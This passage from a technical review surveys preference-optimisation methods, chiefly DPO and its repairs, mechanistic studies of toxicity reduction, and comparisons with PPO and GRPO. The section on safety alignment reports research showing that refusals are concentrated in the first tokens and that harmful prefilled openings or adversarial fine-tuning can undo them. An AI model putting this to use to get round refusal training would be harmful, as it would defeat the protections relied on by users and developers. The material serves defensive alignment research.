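In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO follows. An f-divergence generalises the KL divergence by averaging a function f(t) over the reference model's responses, where t is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so the policy can move probability to any other response without a penalty.

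Suppose some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in the data. Let c be the ratio of policy probability to reference probability at which f is lowest. If c is at most one, the best policies under the weaker objective give each response in the data at most c times its reference probability. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, so both responses in a pair lose at least 63% of their reference probability. Avoiding this requires an f that is lowest at a ratio of one or more. Pipano and colleagues chose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at one and is not convex. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with beta divided by t for each response, so beta doubles if a response's probability halves.

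The condition on f is necessary but not sufficient to prevent displacement. With a beta of 0.1, the SquaredPO loss is practically zero for the second outcome in the worked example, where the preferred response lost 3 nats and the dispreferred one lost 8. Some of SquaredPO's protection against displacement may come from stopping early. If the dispreferred response loses 3 nats and the preferred one stays level, the SquaredPO loss is already 0.002, compared with 0.554 for DPO. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SquaredPO to summarise Reddit posts, and report competitive benchmark results and less displacement than with DPO.

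Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, constrain the pair as a whole. Their penalty is

λ ( log( (p⁺ + p⁻) / (p⁺_ref + p⁻_ref) ) )²

where p is the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token. If the reference values are 0.40 and 0.30, a move to 0.45 and 0.25 costs nothing. A move to 0.35 and 0.15 costs 0.113λ, although it widens the margin more. The penalty pushes both responses up when their total has fallen, and both down when it has risen. Im and colleagues contrast this with an SFT term and DPO-Positive, which they say raise likelihoods unconditionally. That is true of the SFT term, but DPO-Positive's penalty acts only on a preferred response that has fallen below its reference value.

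They applied the penalty to length-normalised DPO and to SimPO. With DPO on UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the preferred responses stayed about the same throughout training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

### Repairs that treat similar pairs differently

Filtering out the pairs that cause trouble also discards whatever the model could have learned from them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps these pairs and changes the loss. Its method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings. It uses DPO on pairs with a large difference, then SFT on the preferred responses from the rest. SFT has no term that lowers the likelihood of the dispreferred response, so it avoids the entanglement within a pair.

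To support the split, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three subsets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower when the ratings within pairs were closer. They then set the threshold at 0.5 points, which sent 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs to SFT, and report higher scores than with DPO and several variants on three benchmarks judged by a model. The subset experiment does not show that displacement caused the lower win rates, because pairs with close ratings are also more likely to have wrong labels, which would hurt DPO even without displacement.

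Chen and colleagues' method, ComPO, learns from such pairs by making many small random changes to the model's output layer and checking whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into a direction for the update. A change that makes both responses less likely does not count as an improvement, even if it widens the margin. Chen and colleagues report better length-controlled win rates on models from five families, and changes in likelihood that are consistent with less displacement.

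Razin and colleagues treat a pair as difficult when its two responses have similar hidden states, Pang and colleagues when they have close ratings, and Chen and colleagues when they have close likelihoods under the reference model. A brief refusal and a long one may have close ratings but very different likelihoods, so results for one definition may not hold for another.

### Who tested the repairs

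| Repair | What it constrains | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Added SFT term | Raises the preferred response throughout training | Independent test of refusal rates by Razin and colleagues |
| APO-Zero | Each response's change from the reference model | Independent test of win rates by Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| IPO, Cal-DPO, DPO-Shift, extended SFT | Margin, reward level, dispreferred term and starting point, respectively | Mouiche and Bahi, as baselines for their own method |
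| DPO-Positive | The preferred response, if it falls below the reference model | Its developers; Razin and colleagues analysed it in theory |
| CHES filtering | Which pairs enter training | Its developers |
| Gate-DPO | The push on unlikely dispreferred responses | Its developers |
| SquaredPO | The penalty on responses in the data | Its developers |
| N-DPO and N-SimPO (normalised rewards) | The pair's total length-normalised probability | Its developers |
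| MixDPO and ComPO | How training uses difficult pairs | Their developers |

The independent tests also have limits. Razin and colleagues had a competing remedy, CHES filtering. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured win rates and mathematics scores, not displacement. In their comparison, APO-Zero scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so a loss designed to keep the preferred response's probability from falling does not necessarily produce better answers.

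### When displacement is harmless

Developers have used DPO successfully for general chat even though displacement is common, so Razin and colleagues infer that it is often harmless there. An open-ended question, such as how to plan a garden, has many good answers, and the probability that the preferred response loses can go to another good answer. The preferred response also usually remains more likely than the dispreferred one.

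Im and colleagues found a further reason why a large fall can do little damage. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10 nats. A single token can account for most of a response's lost probability. A 10-nat fall makes the original response about 22,000 times less likely, but the model's answer may be just as useful if it replaces that token with a good alternative.

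A math problem has few correct answers, so probability that leaves a correct solution will probably go to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of DPO harming mathematical performance may be cases of catastrophic displacement. This could also explain the large drop in the Llama 3 chat model's GSM8K score after DPO, but Meng and colleagues did not trace where the probability went. To find out, a developer would have to sample answers before and after training and check which kinds became more common.

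## What changes in the weights, and editing the weights directly

A model may still be able to write a bad response that training has made improbable. Researchers compare the network's weights and internal signals before and after preference training to find out what it does to such abilities. Other researchers compute a change to the weights directly instead of using a loss on likelihoods.

### DPO and toxic neurons

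Each layer of a language model reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. The value after the last layer is the hidden state. Much of what a layer adds comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an input vector k and an output vector v. If the residual stream is x, the neuron adds

f(k · x) v

The number f(k · x) is the neuron's activation. The function f leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near or slightly below zero.

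In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the residual stream, to recognise toxic comments. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and its weights give a direction in the residual stream that represents toxicity. They then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest to this direction. The closest of these promoted swear words and insults.

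The DPO prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the dispreferred one while the probe steered it towards toxic text. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

The weights hardly changed. Every parameter, including the vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, where 1 means an identical direction. But those neurons activated less, because the residual stream had shifted away from the values that trigger them. The shift came from many small changes in earlier layers, mostly to neurons with slightly negative activations.

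Small changes to many neurons can add up. Suppose, for example, that k has length one and k · x is 0.5 for a toxic neuron, and that 1,000 earlier neurons each have an activation of −0.1. If training moves each of their output vectors by 0.01 in the direction of k, each neuron lowers k · x by 0.001. Together they lower it by 1, to −0.5, and the toxic neuron's activation falls from 0.35 to −0.15.

As a check, Lee and colleagues made seven toxic neurons in the trained model easier to activate. The toxicity score returned to 0.458 and perplexity did not rise. They conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and suspect the KL penalty favours small, widespread changes.

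### How much the toxic neurons explain

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeats the experiment on four models and disputes part of this account. It uses activation patching, which runs the original model but sets chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explain DPO's effect, patching them should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

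| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Patching four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and only 2.5% in Gemma. After DPO, 52–58% of all MLP neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation is positive or negative. Patching all four groups reproduced most or all of DPO's effect.

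That result is weaker than it looks, because the groups contain over half of the neurons and Yang and colleagues chose them by the change they wanted to explain. In a second test, they worked without the DPO model and changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by just 1%, raising or lowering each one depending on the direction of its output vector. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, although the text overlapped less with real Wikipedia sentences.

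Both papers find that DPO barely changes individual weights, spreads its effect over many neurons and leaves the model able to produce toxic text. Lee and colleagues say that these changes lower toxicity by keeping the toxic neurons from activating, while Yang and colleagues say that together they lower toxicity mostly in other ways. The test with seven neurons shows that strongly activating a few neurons is enough to produce toxic text, but it doesn't show whether DPO works by keeping those neurons from activating.

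Both accounts also treat toxicity as one direction, but when Yang and colleagues tried three in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another. *MetaSteer* (2026) models DPO as a shift of the hidden state along a single direction, but its derivation is exact only at the token where the two responses first differ. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that DPO makes toxic features harder to detect in early layers and moves them to later ones.

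### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared released checkpoints of larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, from before and after each stage of training. SFT changed 85–94% of the parameters, while reinforcement learning and preference methods, including DPO, changed far fewer. DPO's changes were spread about evenly across the layers, but the parameters that rescale the residual stream hardly changed.

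This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that activations shift everywhere, because each neuron's input comes from a residual stream that all the earlier layers have altered. However, rounding may exaggerate the sparsity, because storing a weight in the common bfloat16 format erases any change smaller than about 0.2% of its value.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) derives two causes of sparsity in DPO's updates, using an approximation in which the model's outputs change linearly with its weights. First, pairs that the policy already separates widely contribute almost nothing, so the update depends on a small set of difficult pairs. Second, the gradients of the two responses in a pair cancel for parameters that affect both alike. Experiments on models with seven to nine billion parameters confirmed both causes. DPO also interfered with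 other tasks up to 35 times less than SFT did, but that result comes only from GPT-2.

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that DPO disrupts the arrangement of the neurons. It proposes limiting the disruption by training an orthogonal matrix, which rotates weight vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The evidence of disruption is a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, which can distort distances, so it doesn't show how much the disruption matters.

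### Safety training across token positions

A loss on a response's total log-probability does not determine which of its tokens become more or less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a harmful 100-token answer by 10 nats. The whole drop could fall on the first token, or each token could drop by 0.1 nats. The loss is the same in both cases, but the resulting models differ once the first token is in the context. The model with the whole drop on the first token is then as likely as before to finish the answer, while for the other model the remaining 99 tokens are still 9.9 nats less likely.

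Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where the change occurs in chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and computed, at each position t,

KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the answer up to that position, and the two distributions are the next-token predictions of the chat model and of the base model before alignment. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

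A model may need little more than the right opening words to refuse a harmful request. The Llama chat model began its replies to 96% of the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's replies with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

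The training data do little to teach the model more than this. People do not write example answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and in RLHF a model that always opens with a refusal rarely generates harmful text that a reward model could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the effect to the gradients. Once a refusal has begun, its next tokens are already likely, so the loss has little effect on them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their gradients on early tokens.

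DPO also suppresses later tokens, probably because its loss includes every token of the dispreferred response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. The average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trained in stages.

Qi and colleagues deepened the effect by changing the training data. They trained the Llama model on 256 examples, half of the time placing the refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to protect the model's other abilities. The rate of harmful results fell from 42–57% to 3–5% in tests of whether the model could recover from a harmful opening. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

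*SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. It reports that the trained models' predictions diverge strongly from the base model's throughout responses to safety prompts, but only a little on general prompts. High divergence shows only that the predictions changed, so it is evidence of safety only when combined with tests of the responses.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's reply into the middle of a response. The hidden states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation was clearer later in the response. A model can therefore represent a response as harmful and still be likely to continue it.

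### Persistence under later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model for an unrelated task can weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues found that such training changes the first few tokens most, so they proposed a loss that holds those tokens in place:

loss = −Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ( β_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) ) )

The gradient is the SFT gradient for each token multiplied by a weight that starts at 1, as in NPO. The weight falls as the token becomes more likely than it was under the original chat model, and it falls faster when β_t is larger. Qi and colleagues used a β_t of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 2 nats, its weight is 0.54 at the first position, 0.04 at the next four and 0.90 after that. The model can therefore learn the new task mostly through its later tokens.

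The table shows results for the Llama chat model, which gave harmful replies to 1.5% of the test requests before the extra training.

| New task | Harmful replies after SFT | Harmful replies with the new loss | Task score after SFT | Task score with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
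| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The Gemma chat model stayed below 3% with either loss, so the damage from harmless fine-tuning varies between models. When the new data were meant to undo the safety training, the loss kept Llama's rate at 5–11%, compared with 80–91% for SFT. This protects a company that fine-tunes its own model for customers, but anyone with the weights can choose a different loss. Both models date from 2023–24, and newer ones may give different results.

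### Task vectors

Fine-tuning can also supply a change for developers to reuse or reverse. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

Here θ stands for all the weights. Adding λτ to the original weights moves the model towards the new behaviour, and subtracting it moves the model away. The developer chooses the strength λ by testing on held-out data.

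To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the task vector. They scored 1,000 generated texts for each method.

| Method | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| SFT on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |
| Subtracting a random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
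| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, as it did in the unlearning experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning takes smaller steps as the model learns, which limits the size of the task vector. The lead over SFT is uncertain, because it is the difference between eight toxic texts and 18. GPT-2 Large is also far smaller and older than current chat models.

The method needs only examples of the unwanted behaviour, not better responses to pair with them. Its main side effect is worse performance on other tasks. In the largest of Ilharco and colleagues' image classifiers, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the tasks to forget from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on a control task from 75.5% to 72.9%. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) limits this loss by requiring an edited model to keep at least 95% of its performance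 on the control task.

A task vector contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning. Toxic comments also have a typical length, tone and choice of topics, and subtraction removes some of these as well. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, fine-tunes two copies of the model, one on the wanted behaviour and one on its opposite. It then edits the model with the difference between them:

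θ_new = θ + λ ( θ_wanted − θ_opposite )

If the two datasets differ only in the behaviour, changes common to both copies largely cancel. This requires a second dataset and a second training run.

If each copy takes one SFT step of size η, one on the preferred response and the other on the dispreferred one, this difference is η(g⁺ − g⁻), which points in the same direction as DPO's first step. A small edit in this direction can therefore cause likelihood displacement under the same condition as DPO. With more steps, the two methods' updates differ because each copy computes gradients at its own updated weights, and SFT has no weighting term that depends on the margin.

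### Projecting a direction out of the weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, edit a model without any fine-tuning. Their method, ProFS, uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and makes the following changes in the middle and later layers:

1. Compute an average internal vector for each text and subtract the non-toxic one from the toxic one in every pair.
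2. Remove the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic vector, which mostly represents common words and punctuation.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences, using singular value decomposition. ProFS uses two directions for GPT-2 and ten for larger models.
4. Remove these directions from the output vectors of all the MLP neurons in the layer.

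Suppose there is one toxic direction, (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron's output vector is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to the toxic direction, so the neuron can no longer add anything along it.

Uppaal and colleagues relate this to DPO with a simplified model in which a single weight matrix connects the internal vectors to the logits. In this model, the gradient of DPO's first step is found by combining each text's vector with the output vector of its next token, taking the difference between the two texts in each pair, and averaging over the pairs. Averaging cancels the noise in the pairs only slowly, whereas singular value decomposition extracts the shared directions at once. In GPT-2, the toxic directions accounted for much more of DPO's first gradient than of a random matrix, especially in later layers.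 This supports their description of ProFS as a denoised DPO step, but a full DPO run takes many steps, and the gradient changes between them.

With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8%, while DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced it to 36.4%. Perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS and to 29.9 with DPO. On four models with six to seven billion parameters, average scores on seven general tests stayed within about one point of the original models' averages.

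ProFS's advantage over DPO may hold only when data are scarce. ProFS reduced the toxicity score by 44% here, but Yang and colleagues' DPO run on the same model, using a dataset of 24,576 pairs, reduced it by 61%.

Reversing half of the labels also had little effect on ProFS, because its directions depend on products in which each difference appears twice, so its sign cancels. The edit therefore contains almost no information about which text in a pair was better. It removes whatever distinguishes the two kinds of text, which makes sense for toxicity but not for every preference. Uppaal and colleagues also applied ProFS to 500 pairs of general preferences, and the edited Mistral 7B beat the original in 78.2% of comparisons, compared with 74.1% for DPO. Reversing those preferences would have given nearly the same edit, so the gain cannot come from learning which responses people preferred.

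The choice of directions is the main risk. Without the second step, GPT-2's perplexity rose to 94.9 and its text became nonsense.

### Choosing between a loss and an edit

| | DPO | Subtracting a task vector | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Preference pairs, often thousands | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | Pairs; 500 in the main tests |
| Precision | Small shifts throughout the network | Everything the model learned in fine-tuning | A few directions in chosen layers |
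| Wrong labels | Push the policy the wrong way | Add unrelated changes to the vector | Little effect if the two labels are swapped |
| How to check | Sample responses | Sample responses at several strengths | Inspect the directions, then sample responses |

The largest gap in this comparison is that neither Ilharco and colleagues nor Uppaal and colleagues tested in their main experiments whether later fine-tuning restores the behaviour they removed. Nothing in an edited model prevents this, because further training can change the same weights again. A developer could repeat a projection after each round of fine-tuning with little computation, but that would also remove anything useful the model had since learned along the same directions.

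ProFS is the easiest of the three to inspect. Multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. In GPT-2, the first two directions promoted swear words, while the third and fourth promoted general topics such as nations and globalisation. Uppaal and colleagues used cross-validation to choose how many directions to remove, and for GPT-2 they removed the first two. A developer can also confirm that the edited output vectors have no component along the removed directions.

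*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that changing the weights inside a block affects only what the block adds to the residual stream, not what passes around it. Toxic signals from earlier layers or from attention can therefore still reach the logits after a ProFS edit, so the developer has to test the model's responses as well as check its weights.

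## Comparison with reward models and reinforcement learning

Each training step in both RLHF and DPO raises the likelihood of some responses and lowers that of others. RLHF trains on new responses that a reward model scores, while DPO trains on stored pairs of responses.

### The policy gradient

The average reward of the policy's responses has the gradient

∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

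Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling responses, multiplying ∇ log π(y | x) for each response by its reward, and averaging the results. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which SFT on that response would move the model's parameters, and the reward scales the step.

Weighting responses by their raw rewards makes the gradient estimate noisy. If two responses earn rewards of 5 and 7, training raises the likelihood of both. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the average reward for the prompt, and use the advantage A = r − b as the weight. With a baseline of 6, the advantages are −1 and 1, so training lowers the likelihood of the first response and raises that of the second. The baseline does not change the average gradient, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero.

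For a single token, the effect on the logits is the softmax gradient multiplied by the advantage. An advantage of −0.5 therefore pushes the logits half as hard as an advantage of 1, in the opposite direction.

Sampling from the policy also limits how hard training pushes down on unlikely text. Gradient ascent on a stored token's loss pushes its logit down with strength 0.99 at every step if the token has a probability of 0.01. If the policy generates the tokens, it samples this one only once in 100 times on average, so the average push is 0.0099. Stored dispreferred responses lack this limit, which is why DPO needs its weighting term and why the squeezing effect is stronger with off-policy data.

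### PPO and GRPO

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, another network that predicts the reward from the text so far. Because sampling is slow, PPO often takes several training steps on the same responses. During these steps the policy moves away from the version that wrote them, π_old. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability under π_old, and maximises

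min( A ρ, A clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) )

The clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the upward push on the token's probability stops once the token is 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops once the token is 20% less likely.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. The policy writes K responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is

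A_i = (r_i − mean of the K rewards) / (standard deviation of the K rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

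Developers often use GRPO for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, so no reward model is needed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that, besides running the software that updates the weights, a developer has to generate responses, check them, coordinate the machines and repeatedly copy the new weights to the machines that generate text.

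The table compares these methods with DPO and with online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs of responses from the policy.

| | DPO | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | A stored dataset | The policy | The policy | The policy |
| What sets the weight | The policy's and the reference model's probabilities | The same probabilities | Reward minus the value model's prediction | Reward compared with the group's |
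| Can learn from unlabelled prompts | No | Yes, with a reward model | Yes | Yes, with a reward model or a checking program |

### GRPO with two samples

The gradient of GRPO resembles that of DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives it for rewards of 0 or 1, without clipping. If m of the K responses are correct and n are wrong, the direction in which GRPO moves the weights is

( √(mn) / K ) ( ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻ )

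Here ḡ⁺ and ḡ⁻ are the average gradients of log π over the correct and wrong responses, respectively. With one correct and one wrong response, the update is ½(g⁺ − g⁻). DPO's update for a pair is βσ(−u)(g⁺ − g⁻), which has the same direction but a different coefficient.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) concludes that GRPO is "secretly" DPO with responses from the current policy. Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO works mainly by contrasting correct and wrong responses, and that a larger group only provides more contrasts to average. The usual view is that GRPO needs large groups to estimate the baseline accurately. To test their argument, they reduced the group from 16 responses to two. The smaller groups retained 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

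GRPO and DPO also differ in several ways. GRPO's weight depends on how often the policy succeeds, whereas DPO's depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The version of GRPO that Wu and colleagues analyse also averages over the tokens of each response, as SimPO does, so its direction differs from DPO's when the two responses have different lengths. Most importantly, GRPO keeps sampling responses from the policy. Since a step along g⁺ − g⁻ can cause likelihood displacement, GRPO may also move probability from a correct answer to a wrong one. But the policy will then start to produce the wrong answer, and later steps will lower its probability, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset never trains on that answer.

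Group size also affects how much weight each problem gets. By the formula above, with groups of two responses, a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time gets on average 36% as much weight as one it solves half the time. With very large groups, it gets 60% as much. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on models with seven billion parameters. The models learned most from a given number of distinct samples with groups of 32, but the best size for a given amount of computation depended on the budget, with small groups doing better when it was low. A developer with few problems and plenty of computation therefore has reason to use large groups.

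### When the data miss some responses

As an earlier example showed, a finite dataset leaves most of a DPO policy undetermined, so DPO and RLHF can produce different policies. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and one judgement, that response 1 is better than response 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
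| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so the third can take any value. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes, so it rules out response 3. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO could reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO could not reach. The policies PPO could reach include those that exploit errors in the reward model, so DPO does not avoid those errors by leaving the reward model out.

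The zero in the reference model's row is unrealistic, but the problem remains if the probability is tiny. The DPO loss does not depend on the probability of response 3, but the KL penalty penalizes raising it. In a test with eight prompts, eight responses and small networks, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

Even a larger dataset may not constrain the policy enough. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can fail even if its implicit reward is almost exactly right for every response the reference model produces. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the implicit reward of each such response is too low by 0.1. The errors cancel within every pair, so the DPO loss is as low as it would be for the best policy. But each response's probability is too low by a factor of e, so together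 these responses get only 37% of the probability, and the other 63% goes to text the reference model would never produce.

RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores are bounded. If all scores lie between −R and R, the reference model achieves an objective of at least −R, while a policy with KL divergence D from the reference model achieves at most R − βD. The best policy must do at least as well as the reference model, so its KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. The data then only have to cover policies within that limit, whereas DPO's guarantee requires them to cover every policy DPO could produce. Twenty nats still allows some responses to become vastly more likely, so the guarantee is useful only if the reference model already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

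#### Measuring the drift

Song and colleagues designed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to restore the missing penalty. HyPO uses the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty that it estimates from fresh responses. These responses need no labels, so HyPO trains no reward model or value model. The table shows results for summarising Reddit posts, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | KL divergence from the reference model |
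|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also drifted less than DPO when Song and colleagues trained both for five passes over the data. This suggests that drift on text outside the dataset, which the DPO loss does not measure, partly causes the over-optimisation that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in DPO runs. However, HyPO's win rates were still below published results for PPO on the same task, so the penalty does not remove the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

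Moving probability to responses outside the data can also be useful. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, the logits depend on a few shared features and the dataset leaves out the best response. Suppose responses 1, 2 and 3 lie in order along one feature, response 3 is best, and annotators saw only the first two and preferred response 2. Training increases the logits in the direction from 1 to 2, which raises the logit of response 3 most. Responses 1 and 2 can then both lose probability to response 3. Whether displacement helps or harms thus depends on whether the model's features match what people prefer.

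### When the model cannot represent the reward

A network also cannot set the probability of each response independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this can make DPO fail even with unlimited, correctly labelled data on every response.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses logits of θ, −θ and 0. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Annotators usually prefer response 1, and the policy can only match this by raising θ, which makes response 2, the best one, less likely. The table shows the results for a beta of 1, with an RLHF policy that has the same single parameter and a correct reward model.

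| Response | True reward | Before training | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.664 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

In this example, DPO lowers the average reward even though every label agrees with the true rewards. If most comparisons had been between responses 1 and 2, DPO would have moved θ in the direction that raises the average reward. RLHF weights responses by how often the policy produces them, so if the reward model is correct, the update does not depend on which pairs the annotators saw. The example assumes a correct reward model, which is the best case for RLHF, since real reward models are wrong on some responses.

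Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number δ:

loss = −log σ( u + δ⁺ − δ⁻ )

A penalty restricts the extra numbers to changes in reward that would not affect the RLHF policy. The numbers can then account for preferences that the policy cannot represent, such as the preference for response 1 over response 3, so those preferences no longer distort θ. The developer discards the extra numbers after training.

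Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on part of MMLU-Pro itself raised accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO, so the gap between these two methods was larger when the training data differed from the test. The main experiments do not include RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO reaches its intended solution in a large model.

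### PPO and DPO on harder tasks

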